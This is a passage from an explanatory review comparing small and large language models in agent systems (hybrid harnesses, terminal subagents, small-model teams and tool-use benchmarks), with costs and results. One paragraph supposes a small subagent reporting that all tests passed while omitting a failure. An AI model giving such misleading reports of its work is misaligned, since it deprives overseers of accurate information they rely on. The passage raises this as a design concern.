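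In one run, the agent had to put a clean ladle on the dining table. The small model picked up the ladle at its second action, then kept putting it down and picking it up again without washing it. The 27B model took over after the ninth action and finished in six more. Without the 27B model, the small model continued until it ran out of steps.

Replacing the 9B model in the hybrid with the cheaper Qwen3.5 4B raised the cost per solved task from 363 to 394. Qwen3.5 4B solved only two tasks alone. The hybrid that used it solved 65, but the 27B model had to make four fifths of the calls.

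SwiftSage did well when it returned control to its small model after each call, but returning control after one step worked poorly here. Training is a likely reason for the difference. SwiftSage's trained small model could handle the routine parts of its tasks and needed help mainly with surprises. An untrained 9B model often fails at the routine parts too, so it soon needs help again. Training may even make the large model unnecessary. A 1.5B agent trained by Feng, Xue and colleagues completed 86% of ALFWorld tasks by itself, though it received a list of admissible actions.

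Lei and Huang also directly tested the effect of late calls on 34 runs that the small model had failed. The 27B model completed 21 of them when it took over at the step that DeepSeek recommended, 23 when it took over three steps earlier and 18 three steps later. These results fit the idea that late calls are less useful, but a difference of a few runs could be due to chance, and most mistakes in ALFWorld are reversible.

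The weighted cost of calls differs from the actual bill. Before the large model can continue, it has to read everything the small model has done, and a provider charges for those tokens.

### Terminus-4B: the large model stays in charge

Coding agents often divide work the other way round. A large model plans and edits the program, and passes narrow jobs to subagents, separate agents with their own records. One such job is running terminal commands, for example to build and test the program. The output can be thousands of lines long, but the main agent needs only a few of them. If the main agent reads the output itself, the text stays in its record and takes up space at every later step.

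In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang (2026) asked whether a 4B model could do this job as well as the frontier models that usually do it. They trained Qwen3 4B first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which another language model scored its attempts against a list of criteria. According to a secondhand summary, SuanNi's *Can a 4B Small Model Replace Top-Tier Closed-Source LLMs?*, the team used about 3,200 terminal tasks from open-source projects in five programming languages. The subagent returns a report of about 200 words with the command, the result and the location of any important errors.

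Garg and colleagues tested main agents with no subagent and with various subagents, including untrained Qwen3 4B, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.3-Codex. They used SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents fix problems in real software, and Microsoft's internal C# version of it. They report that Terminus-4B reduced the main agent's token use by up to about 30% compared with no subagent, without affecting the success rate, and that it often did better than the frontier models in the same role.

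According to SuanNi, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31.5% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Terminus-4B as its subagent and 30.0% without one. With the subagent, Opus also ran 73.7% fewer terminal commands itself. The difference in success is too small to show that the subagent helped, but it supports the claim that delegation did no harm. The 31.5% is the pair's score, with Opus doing the planning, so it doesn't mean that a 4B model can repair software at that rate on its own.

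Training made the small model a useful subagent. SuanNi describes a test in which the main agent had no terminal and had to delegate every command. With untrained Qwen3 4B as the subagent, token use rose by 9.5% and the main agent called the subagent 1.51 times as often. Terminus-4B matched the best result with Opus as the subagent.

The main agent's savings come from keeping long output out of its record, which a large subagent could also do. A small subagent makes that service cheap. If delegation removes a share s of the main agent's cost, the total is

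cost with subagent = (1 − s) × c_main + c_sub.

Suppose a task costs $1.00 with no subagent, and delegation cuts the large model's cost by 30%. The total is then $0.72 with a small subagent that costs $0.02, or $0.95 with a frontier subagent that costs $0.25 for the same reading. Even with a free subagent, the total would be $0.70, because the large model still does all the planning. SwiftSage's design can save more, since a run without problems may need the large model very little.

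### Who delegates, and who notices a mistake

In SwiftSage, the harness follows fixed rules for when to call the large model, whereas with Terminus-4B, the large model decides when to delegate. Coding agents also differ in how they delegate. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI leaves the whole decision to the model, while OpenCode offers subagents with fixed roles and permissions.

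A large model that delegates work may not use the cheaper model available to it. In one experiment in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was the main agent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 was the default subagent. The main agent still ran 17 of 32 subagents on Opus 5.5 in one project and 5 of 14 in another. This may have made sense for difficult work, but it reduces the savings a developer can expect.

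*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the main agent to delegate only well-defined, self-contained jobs and to keep any work that its next step depends on. That advice suits subagents that save time by working in parallel. Delegating terminal work often breaks the second rule, because the main agent needs the test results before it can continue, but it can still be worthwhile when the aim is to save tokens.

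SwiftSage's rules catch rejected commands and long periods without progress. They miss a command that is valid but wrong, such as pouring away a substance the agent will need later, unless someone has marked that command as critical. GPT-4 may detect the error when it next reads the history, but the substance will already be gone. The harness can reject invalid commands from GPT-4, but nothing checks whether its plan makes sense.

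With Terminus-4B, the large model can detect a report that contradicts its other information about the program, and it can normally run the command again itself. A plausible but false report is more dangerous. If the 4B subagent writes that all tests passed and leaves out one failure, the large model has no log in its record to contradict the report. Running fewer commands itself uses fewer tokens but also gives the large model fewer chances to discover such an error. The harness could attach the terminal's exit code, which normally shows whether a command succeeded, so that the large model doesn't have to rely on the subagent's report. The subagent can't correct a bad plan because it receives only the job it has to do.

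## Several small agents against one large model: the GAIA experiments

SwiftSage and Terminus-4B both rely on a large model. A team of only small models would avoid the expense of running one, provided the small models can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in sizes including 4B, 8B and 32B. One model, the orchestrator, divides a question into jobs and passes them to a few specialised helpers, which search the web, write code or read attached files.

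GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, at three levels of difficulty. Each question has one short answer that a program can check, but finding it often takes several tools. One question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his record pace. The agent has to find his record and the Moon's smallest distance from Earth, do the calculation, round the result and give it in thousands of hours. In one run, a 32B system did the calculation but answered 17000 instead of 17, which counts as a failure.

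The first report, from January 2026, used only GAIA. It found that tools brought the most reliable gains at every size, and that small models with tools could match or beat much larger ones without them. This comparison favours the small models because only they had tools. The same was true when Kang and colleagues' 3B agent with a search engine beat a 7B model without one.

Later versions also compared teams of small agents with single large models that had direct access to the tools. According to an ICLR abstract covering GAIA-style tasks, the teams "consistently outperform" the large models. The latest version adds tests of factual retrieval, multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts), science and mathematics, and claims only that the teams "can outperform" them. The claim became weaker as the tests became more varied, so the advantage probably depends on the task.

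### Reasoning by the orchestrator and by its helpers

Żywot and colleagues turned on written reasoning for either the orchestrator alone or every agent. Reasoning by the orchestrator improved results the most, while reasoning by the other agents did little or made results worse.

One task was to find which shop in a mall had the lowest ratio of revenue to rent, using an attached spreadsheet. An 8B orchestrator opened the file twice and returned an empty answer. With reasoning switched on, it first planned to divide revenue by rent in each row and find the smallest result, then again opened the file twice and answered correctly.

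Helpers that reason tend to write long, structured reports instead of the one fact the orchestrator needs. One task was to find the three-letter code of a country that sent one athlete to the 1928 Olympics. When every agent reasoned, the team made six searches and nine calls to a note-keeping helper, then answered with something like a heading. Reasoning can also mislead the orchestrator. In some runs, the orchestrator did a calculation itself, got it wrong and never called the helper that writes code.

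Some of the gains on the science questions came from the orchestrator's own reasoning rather than from teamwork. In two examples, it called no helpers whether reasoning was on or off, but answered correctly only with reasoning on. A team's higher score on such a test may therefore come from one model reasoning for longer.

### How much the orchestrator's size matters

Żywot and colleagues also found that the team's performance depended mainly on the orchestrator's size, and much less on the size of its helpers. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested the same idea separately on 3,869 questions that mostly require combining facts from Wikipedia. The orchestrator could delegate in up to four rounds, and each helper had up to three turns to search and report. A Qwen3 32B model then wrote the team's final answer from the helpers' reports.

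The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over four runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about 167 times as large as the 1.7B model.

| Model | Works alone with the search tool | Is both orchestrator and helper | Orchestrates 1.7B helpers | Helps a DeepSeek-V4-Flash orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20.2 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.9 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
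| Qwen3 8B | 24.3 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.9 | 36.6 | 32.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.4 | 36.9 | 33.9 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 41.8 |

Replacing a 1.7B orchestrator with DeepSeek-V4-Flash added 11.3 points. Replacing the 1.7B helpers added only 2.6 points when DeepSeek was already the orchestrator.

Cai and colleagues give an example of a small orchestrator's mistake. The task was to find the paternal grandmother of a Scottish earl. As orchestrator, DeepSeek sent a 1.7B helper requests for the earl's father and then the father's mother, and the helper identified both correctly. A 1.7B orchestrator first requested the earl's mother instead. The helper identified her correctly, and the system then researched the wrong side of the family.

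The difference between the roles is smaller among models of ordinary size. In a team of 1.7B models, replacing the orchestrator with a 14B model adds 4.4 points, and then replacing the helpers with 14B models adds another 4.3. Small helpers may be good enough only when a very capable orchestrator gives them precise requests. DeepSeek also has more stored knowledge than the Qwen models, which may help it choose what to request. Cai and colleagues left out the 256 questions that the orchestrator answered without search, but stored knowledge could still have shaped its requests on the others.

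A team of 8B models, with a 32B model producing the final answers, got about as many exact matches as a 32B model working alone, 31.7% against 31.4%. The system still needed a large model, but only for one part. When a language model accepted any answer with the right meaning, the team scored lower than the single 32B model, 45.3% against 50.7%. The team's advantage in exact matches may therefore come partly from better-worded answers.

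Separating the roles helped even without a larger model to write the answers. Qwen3 32B scored 5.5 points higher when it filled all the roles than when it worked alone. A likely reason is that the helpers' short reports keep long text out of the orchestrator's record, as with Terminus-4B.

Training can improve a small helper considerably. The untrained 1.7B model searched only once in 99.8% of its jobs, even when the first search had not found the answer. A larger DeepSeek model searched at least twice in 40% of its jobs. Cai and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on correct runs, and included two-search runs only if the larger model had failed when limited to one search. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as orchestrator, the trained helper brought the score to 41.8%, the same as with DeepSeek helpers, and used 37% fewer tokens. An 8B model trained to answer whole questions by itself did worse as a helper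 than the untrained 1.7B model on the measure that accepts any answer with the right meaning, probably because it planned again instead of doing the job it received.

The orchestrator may matter more as tasks get harder. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) found that small agents match larger ones on simple research and programming tasks but fall behind as the tasks become more complex.

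### When a team of small models adds only overhead

In *Rethinking Scale*, the largest of these comparisons, Wang and Brorsson (2026) found little benefit from teams of agents. They tested 27 open models, almost all under 10B parameters, on 50 examples from each of 20 financial datasets. The tasks ranged from judging the tone of a headline to predicting bankruptcy. They tested each model in three ways, without further training: answering directly, acting as a single agent with a calculator and two search tools, and filling every role in a team of four.

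| System | Runs that returned a valid response | Average relative gain in quality | Tokens per example | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99.7% | 0 | 2,356 | 12.4 |
| Single agent with tools | 79.9% | 4.85 | 8,040 | 23.3 |
| Team | 72.0% | 0.36 | 14,618 | 22.8 |

The team used 82% more tokens than the single agent and did worse on average. A model that has to choose a tool, format the request and read the result has more chances to fail than one that only writes an answer. Single agents often ran out of space for their records, while team supervisors often failed to hand over the task or never tried to.

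The quality figures exaggerate the single agent's lead. They average the relative improvement over a direct answer, so an increase from 2% to 40% counts as a gain of 19, while an increase from 60% to 75% counts as 0.25. A few tasks where direct answers scored near zero could account for most of the 4.85.

This team also differs from those in the GAIA experiments in that the supervisor is not allowed to divide a question into parts. It has to give the whole question to exactly one of three specialists, then pass on the answer. This adds a step that can fail, and no specialist has all three of the single agent's tools. Many of the tasks need only one judgement, so there was often nothing to divide. The team did better than the single agent on bankruptcy prediction for most sizes of model, usually by a small margin.

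Wang and Brorsson recommend falling back on a direct answer when an agent gets stuck. Direct answers remained competitive for simple jobs such as finding names in a text. The 270M version of Google's Gemma 3 did best on most tasks by answering directly, because its agents usually failed to run.

### Does teamwork help only capable models?

Some evidence suggests that a team of agents improves an ability the model already has but can't supply one it lacks. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) had four older models read invented documents and guess a hidden string. The documents gave the string's parts together in the easy version, but in the hard version the model might have to connect a relative's name in one section with a birth year in another.

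In the team, one agent extracted facts, a second suggested how the string was built, and a third produced guesses. If the guesses failed, the second agent revised its suggestion. Each combination of model, system and difficulty had only 15 trials, and the table shows how many were solved.

| Model | Active parameters | Hard, single agent | Hard, team | Easy, single agent | Easy, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
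| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 5 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B total) | about 12B | 6 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | about 2.4B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The counts don't support Steele and Katz's conclusion that teamwork significantly helped Llama 3 and Mixtral but did not help the two weaker models. DeepSeek-V2, one of the weaker two, solved no hard tasks alone and four with a team, while Mixtral gained two.

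The paper's significance figures seem to compare each team with a simple rule-based program that solved one task in 15, rather than with the same model working alone. The paper reports p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) below 0.001 for Llama 3 and of 0.014 for Mixtral. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, reproduces these figures for the comparison with the rule-based program. For the comparison with the same model alone, it gives about 0.03 for Llama 3 and 0.72 for Mixtral. Only Llama 3's gain is therefore hard to attribute to chance, and even that is uncertain after four such comparisons.

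Besides dividing the work, the team had the advantage of learning which guesses had failed. When Steele and Katz removed this feedback from the Mixtral team, it solved five hard tasks instead of eight, one fewer than Mixtral alone.

They also suggest that active parameters predict reasoning better than total parameters, since Mixtral performed more like a 12B model than a 47B one. But Llama 2 13B has about as many active parameters as Mixtral, and as a team it solved three hard tasks to Mixtral's eight. Llama 3 8B has fewer active parameters but solved twelve. The four models come from different developers and generations, so differences in training could easily hide any effect of active parameters.

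The clearest result is Mixtral's drop on easy tasks, from 13 correct answers to 3. A team of agents that keeps searching for hidden connections can miss an answer stated in the text.

### AppWorld: one 8B model in three roles

A team can also be a single model that the harness calls with different instructions. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3 8B on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, without training the model further. They tested it on AppWorld, which simulates nine apps that programs can control through 457 commands. To complete a task, the agent writes code that logs in to the apps, finds information and makes changes.

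The bare model completed 9 of 168 tasks (5.4%) at 16-bit precision. Many failures began when it called a command without reading the documentation and got a parameter wrong. It then tried one variation after another instead of looking the command up. The error messages filled its record and pushed out the login tokens it had obtained, so it had to log in again, which used up more space.

The two added roles interrupt this sequence at different points:

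- The summariser shortens the record when it gets too long, but has to copy login tokens and important results exactly.
- The corrector checks the agent's code before the harness runs it. It sees the documentation and the latest result but none of the earlier conversation, so it can't imitate the agent's previous mistakes.

With both added roles, the model completed 15 tasks (8.9%), all at the easiest of three levels, where its success rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. It completed no tasks at the two harder levels, with or without these roles.

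A version of the model compressed to 4 bits had room for a longer record, and with the added roles it completed 10 tasks, up from 5. McClendon and colleagues also tested this version with the corrector alone, and it completed 8. They had GPT-4o assign each remaining failure to a main cause. Failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, as one would expect if the corrector was reading the documentation. Login failures barely changed, from 46 to 43, although preserving login tokens was one of the summariser's main jobs. Reasoning and planning failures rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think the added roles exposed these problems by removing simpler errors that used to end the run first.

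The corrector can also cause errors. On long tasks, it sometimes invented a login token or user number because the real one was in the part of the record it couldn't see.

In AppWorld's original evaluation, DeepSeek-Coder 33B completed 7.1% of the same tasks, Llama 3 70B 20.8% and GPT-4o 48.8%. The 8B model with three roles finished fewer than a fifth as many tasks as GPT-4o. It finished about three more than the 33B model, but that difference could easily be chance. The three models in the original evaluation date from 2024 or earlier and had no summariser or corrector.

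The bare model's score may also be unusually low. McClendon and colleagues mention that another project measured an average of 14.97% for Qwen3 8B over four attempts per task, without added memory. They attribute the gap to the multiple attempts. Extra attempts raise the chance of succeeding at least once, but the average still estimates the success rate of a single attempt. Differences in the harness, the sampling or the space for the record are more likely causes. If so, a better basic setup might help this 8B model more than the two extra roles did.

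### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a team and a single model gives both the same tools and limits how much computation each can use. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, come closest to this. They tested nine closed models in 260 combinations of model, task and system. Single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and maximum total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team.

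The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, since different agents could examine different documents at once. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A team might use up steps by assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent can already see, neither of which helps build the wall.

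Teams seldom helped once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), treats this threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a general law. Small models usually start below it, so they have more room to gain from a team. But Kim and colleagues tested no open models of known size. Qwen3 8B also gained only six tasks in AppWorld, although it started far below the threshold.

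Equal limits don't guarantee equal use, so a fair comparison also has to count the tokens of every agent in the team. If attention is left out, a team of small models uses less computation than a single large model as long as

tokens used by the team / tokens used by the large model < N_L / N_S,

where N_L and N_S are the active parameters of the large and small models. An 8B team can therefore use up to four times as many tokens as a dense 32B model. With the token counts from the finance study, where the team used 1.8 times as many as the single agent, the 8B team would need less than half as much computation. It would still have to solve enough tasks to make that saving worthwhile, and a paid search costs the same whatever the size of the model that requests it.

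Researchers who study a small model's failures and write instructions to prevent them should do the same for the large model. They should do this using tasks that are not in the test. McClendon and colleagues say that they analysed failures on AppWorld's training tasks, but their table labels these as test tasks, and its total of 163 equals the number of test tasks that the 4-bit model failed. If the test failures did guide the design, the gain on new tasks could be smaller than the reported gain.

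A fair comparison should also test the large model in a team. When Cai and colleagues organised every model into teams in the same way, Qwen3 8B gained 7.4 points and Qwen3 32B gained 5.5, so the 32B model's lead fell from 7.1 points to 5.2.

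## Which tool-use tasks still need a large model: AgentFloor

SwiftSage and Terminus-4B bring in a second model during a task. A developer can also assign some kinds of task to a small model and others to a large one beforehand, but this requires knowing which kinds a small model can handle. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small models are good enough for most of an agent's calls to a language model.

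### The case for small models by default

Belcak and colleagues argue that most agents use only a small part of a large model's ability. An agent may call a model thousands of times to pull a date out of an email, fill in the arguments of a command or write a summary to a fixed template. Broader abilities, such as discussing poetry, don't help with these tasks and make the model more expensive to run. Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7B model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70B to 175B parameters. Fine-tuning a small model, which means training it further on examples of one job, takes only a few GPU-hours. A developer can therefore train one for each recurring job and teach it the single output format that the harness accepts.

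This holds only if the harness divides the work into narrow jobs and a large model remains available for open conversation and general reasoning. The developer usually also has to fine-tune the small models for their jobs. Belcak and colleagues argue that well-divided jobs are so simple that it doesn't matter if a large model always understands language better than a small one of the same generation, which is a common objection. They are less sure about price. A provider can keep one large model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model may sit idle between requests from a single customer. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether this cancels the savings.

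Belcak and colleagues also estimated what share of calls small models could take over in three open-source agents. Their estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots. These are judgements based on what each agent does, and they did not test them by replacing calls. Their employer, NVIDIA, sells the processors that run models of all sizes. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, a summary of the argument for developers, recommends the company's own small models and fine-tuning software.

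The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends using small models by default and large ones for cases such as complex reasoning over many facts, safety-critical judgement and very long texts. Neither work measured which tasks need a large model.

### Six kinds of task

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) examines which tool-use tasks still need a large model. It compares 16 open models, from 0.27B to 32B parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 16,542 runs. None of the models had special training for the tasks, so this is a stricter test than Belcak and colleagues' position requires.

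AgentFloor has 30 tasks, five at each of six levels. The models use eight simple tools for actions such as searching a small database, looking up a record, checking a condition and submitting a decision. The incident summary and the procurement bundle below are AgentFloor tasks, and the other examples are hypothetical.

- **No tools (1 step).** The model summarises an incident and has to cover every required element.
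- **One call (2 steps).** It looks up the price of a particular printer.
- **Two-step chain (4 steps).** It searches for a supplier by name, then uses the record number it finds to look up the delivery time.
- **Branching (6 steps).** It checks whether a printer is in stock. If so, it orders the printer, and if not, it finds the cheapest alternative.
- **Several sources (8 steps).** Two records give different prices, and it has to work out which one to use.
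- **Long planning (10 steps).** It puts together a procurement bundle, which takes about eight calls, while keeping to constraints that apply throughout, such as a total budget.

The numbers in brackets are step limits. To pass, a run must reach the right answer, make the required sequence of tool calls, and avoid faults such as inventing a tool or repeating an identical call. The harness accepts only calls made through the model's built-in tool-calling format, so it ignores correct calls written as ordinary text.

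### Equal on average

The table gives the percentage of runs that GPT-5 and 11 of the open models each passed. Costs for the open models are for a Mac Studio.

| Model | No tools | One call | Two-step chain | Branching | Several sources | Long planning | All tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 29 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 | 44 | $0.0035 |
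| Granite 4 3B | 84 | 80 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 40 | $0.0005 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 | 49 | $0.0028 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 | 55 | $0.0010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 41 | $0.0039 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 | $0.0031 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88 | 92 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 48 | $0.0054 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 96 | 93 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 38 | $0.0014 |
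| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 | 60 | $0.0022 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 48 | $0.012 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 | 60 | $0.033 |

On matched runs, Google's Gemma 4 26B (4B active) passed 60.0% and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Ministral 3 8B did best among models with up to 10B parameters, at 55%.

Before analysing the results, Karmakar and Chatterjee decided to treat scores within 10 points of each other as practically equal. Because any measured difference is partly luck, they also required the whole range of plausible differences to lie within 10 points in either direction. Over all tasks, that range ran from 4.0 points in GPT-5's favour to 5.1 in Gemma's, so the two models count as equivalent. On two-step chains, the 95% range was far wider, from 24 points in GPT-5's favour to 7 in Gemma's. The test has too few runs to show whether the models are equal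 there or GPT-5 is much better.

The two models differ widely by kind of task, but in the average, Gemma's lead on tasks without tools offsets GPT-5's lead on long planning, where Gemma passed no runs. Gemma's lead without tools comes from a single task, the incident summary, which accounts for all nine of GPT-5's failures on those tasks. GPT-5 reworded the source in technical terms that a keyword-matching program did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't attribute these failures to the harness, since smaller models usually passed, but a keyword match can reject a good paraphrase. Passing those nine runs would raise GPT-5's overall score by about three points, which would probably still leave the two models within the margin.

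### Where performance drops

Pass rates drop most steeply between two-step chains and branching tasks. The average for the 16 open models fell from 57% to 23%, and GPT-5's rate fell from 82% to 51%. Errors compound as tasks need more calls, but that explains only part of the drop. Qwen3 14B passed 92% of one-call runs and 84% of two-step chains, about what compounding would predict (0.92² is 85%). At the same rate it would pass 61% of tasks with six calls, but it passed only 16% of the branching tasks, which allow at most six steps. Choosing what to do next was evidently harder for it than making another call.

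Karmakar and Chatterjee also looked for the smallest model that reliably reaches a given standard, counting a model only if the lower end of its 95% range met that standard. By this rule, a 4B model reached 80% on tasks without tools, and a 3B model did so on single tool calls. No open model reached 80% on two-step chains, though a 2B model reached 70%. On the three harder levels, no open model reached 60%.

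These results don't clearly show that long planning needs a large model, because none of the models could do it reliably. GPT-5 passed 10% of those runs, which was better than Gemma but too low for a business to rely on. Ministral 3 8B passed 16%, although its range overlaps with GPT-5's.

GPT-5 is also no longer a frontier model. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and later GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 leads Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard agent tasks, with 25.6%. A current large model might pass far more of the long planning tasks than GPT-5 did.

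The ranges of plausible scores also come from repeating and rewording the same five tasks at each level, so they are a poor guide to how a model would do on five different ones. AgentFloor's tools always work. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested large models with unreliable tools, and GPT-5.4 solved only 45% of the tasks. It is unclear whether unreliable tools would hurt small models more or less than large ones.

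### When the larger model did worse

Ministral 3 14B scored lower than its 8B sibling at every level. It passed 24% of one-call runs, while the 8B model passed 84%. Karmakar and Chatterjee have no explanation for this. Mistral Small 3.2 24B passed 93% of one-call runs but only 16% of two-step chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that its tool-call format did not work properly with the harness, in which case the score doesn't reflect the model's ability. The 4B Nemotron had the highest score of any open model on tasks with several sources.

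So a developer can't assume that a larger model will do better, even within the same family. A fault in the harness, the software between a model and its tools, can matter more than billions of parameters. Testing the exact combination of model and harness would reveal such a fault.

### What each solved task costs

Karmakar and Chatterjee assume the Mac costs $0.50 an hour. Gemma takes 9.6 seconds per attempt, so each attempt costs $0.0013 and each solved task costs $0.0022. GPT-5 costs $0.033 per solved task, about 15 times as much. On an H100 rented at $2.50 an hour, Gemma costs $0.011 per solved task, a third as much as GPT-5. Gemma is also faster, taking 16 seconds per solved task compared with 41 for GPT-5.

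These figures cover only the time the machine is working. If the Mac were busy 7% of the time and its owner also had to pay for the idle time, a task solved by Gemma would cost about as much as one solved by GPT-5. Belcak and colleagues left this objection about idle machines open. Open models also aren't always cheaper. Qwen3 32B produces such long reasoning that a solved task costs $0.062 on a rented processor, nearly twice GPT-5's price.

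An average over all the tasks also makes models that solve only easy ones look better than they are. Granite 4 3B costs 1/71 as much as GPT-5 per solved task, but more than 90% of the runs it passed were at the three easiest levels.

### Different failures, different remedies

Gemma and GPT-5 failed the long planning tasks in different ways. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of runs and called nonexistent tools in 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool. In 39% of runs it made at least two successful calls but stopped before finishing, and in another 24% it described a plan but made at most one call.

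One of the four changes Karmakar and Chatterjee tried was to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the model must call the tool for submitting a decision. On the procurement bundle, this took Ministral 3 8B from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The model had already made the right calls but had written its answer as text instead of submitting it. The same sentence did not help GPT-5, Gemma and two other models, which went wrong before they had anything to submit.

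Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's score on the procurement bundle from 1 out of 9 to 4 out of 9. It made no difference on the other nine tasks at the two hardest levels, where GPT-5 stopped long before it reached the limit. More steps would probably not help Gemma much, since it would have more chances to invent tools.

On two-step chains, turning off written reasoning raised the Qwen3 32B model's score by 12 points but lowered the 14B model's by 12 and the 8B model's by 9. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the smaller models need written reasoning to put a chain together, while the 32B model can do so without it and uses up its output on reasoning when it is turned on.

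The last change was a prompt to plan first, then act, then submit, and it lowered the scores of all four models tested. Over all tasks, Gemma lost 5 points, Qwen3 32B lost 6, Nemotron 4B lost 14 and Ministral 3 8B lost 33. The prompt prohibited tool calls during planning. Ministral followed this instruction and wrote a careful plan, but then answered in prose without starting to act. A separate planning call, as in SwiftSage, would probably have prevented this.

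### Longer chains on real services

AgentFloor's tasks are small and artificial, but *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) has 750 tasks built from 121 real services, such as databases and financial data feeds. Agents reach these services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A task counts as solved only if all three attempts succeed.

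Averaged over 24 models, the success rate was 39% for tasks with a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. No model solved 31% of the tasks. Kamiński and colleagues don't break down the results by both length and model size, so they don't show whether small models lose more on long chains. The overall scores do allow some comparisons by size:

| Model | Parameters | Tasks solved |
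|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | undisclosed | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35B (3B active) | 48.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | undisclosed | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 22.1% |
| xLAM-2 8B | 8B | 19.5% |
| ToolACE-2 8B | 8B | 17.5% |
| Hammer 2.1 7B | 7B | 9.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3B | 7.2% |

Qwen3.5 4B beat every 7B and 8B model but solved only about half as many tasks as the best model. Three of the models it beat, xLAM-2, ToolACE-2 and Hammer, come from projects that train models specifically to call tools. Belcak and colleagues cite xLAM-2 8B as evidence for their position because it had surpassed GPT-4o at tool calling. In this comparison, it did no better than Qwen3 8B, a general model of the same size. Training that raises scores on short tool-calling tests doesn't necessarily help with long tasks on unfamiliar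 services.

The scores are probably too low for all the models. In one task, the model must compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and the request lists ticker information, quarterly earnings and a year of prices. The scoring program also requires annual balance sheets and income statements, which the request covers only with the phrase "financial health". When people reviewed the results of the strongest locally run model, they agreed with 95% of the passes but would have passed half of the runs that the program failed.

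Each model also received the tools it needed along with only eight distracting ones, an advantage that real agents may lack. When four of the API-served models had to find their tools in a catalogue of 1,168, their accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points.

### Parameter count or general knowledge?

*Herding CATs* (Agostino and D'Souza, 2026) tested whether parameter count or scores on the MMLU exam predicted agent scores. The 22 models, from 0.6B to 35B parameters, attempted 115 practical tasks such as editing files, searching the web and writing scripts. They could retry up to five times after seeing the error.

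Agent scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with MMLU scores. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.64 with the logarithm of parameter count. A model's general ability is therefore a better guide to its agent score than its size, though the two are related. Qwen3 4B solved 73% of the tasks, while the larger Gemma 3 27B solved 57%.

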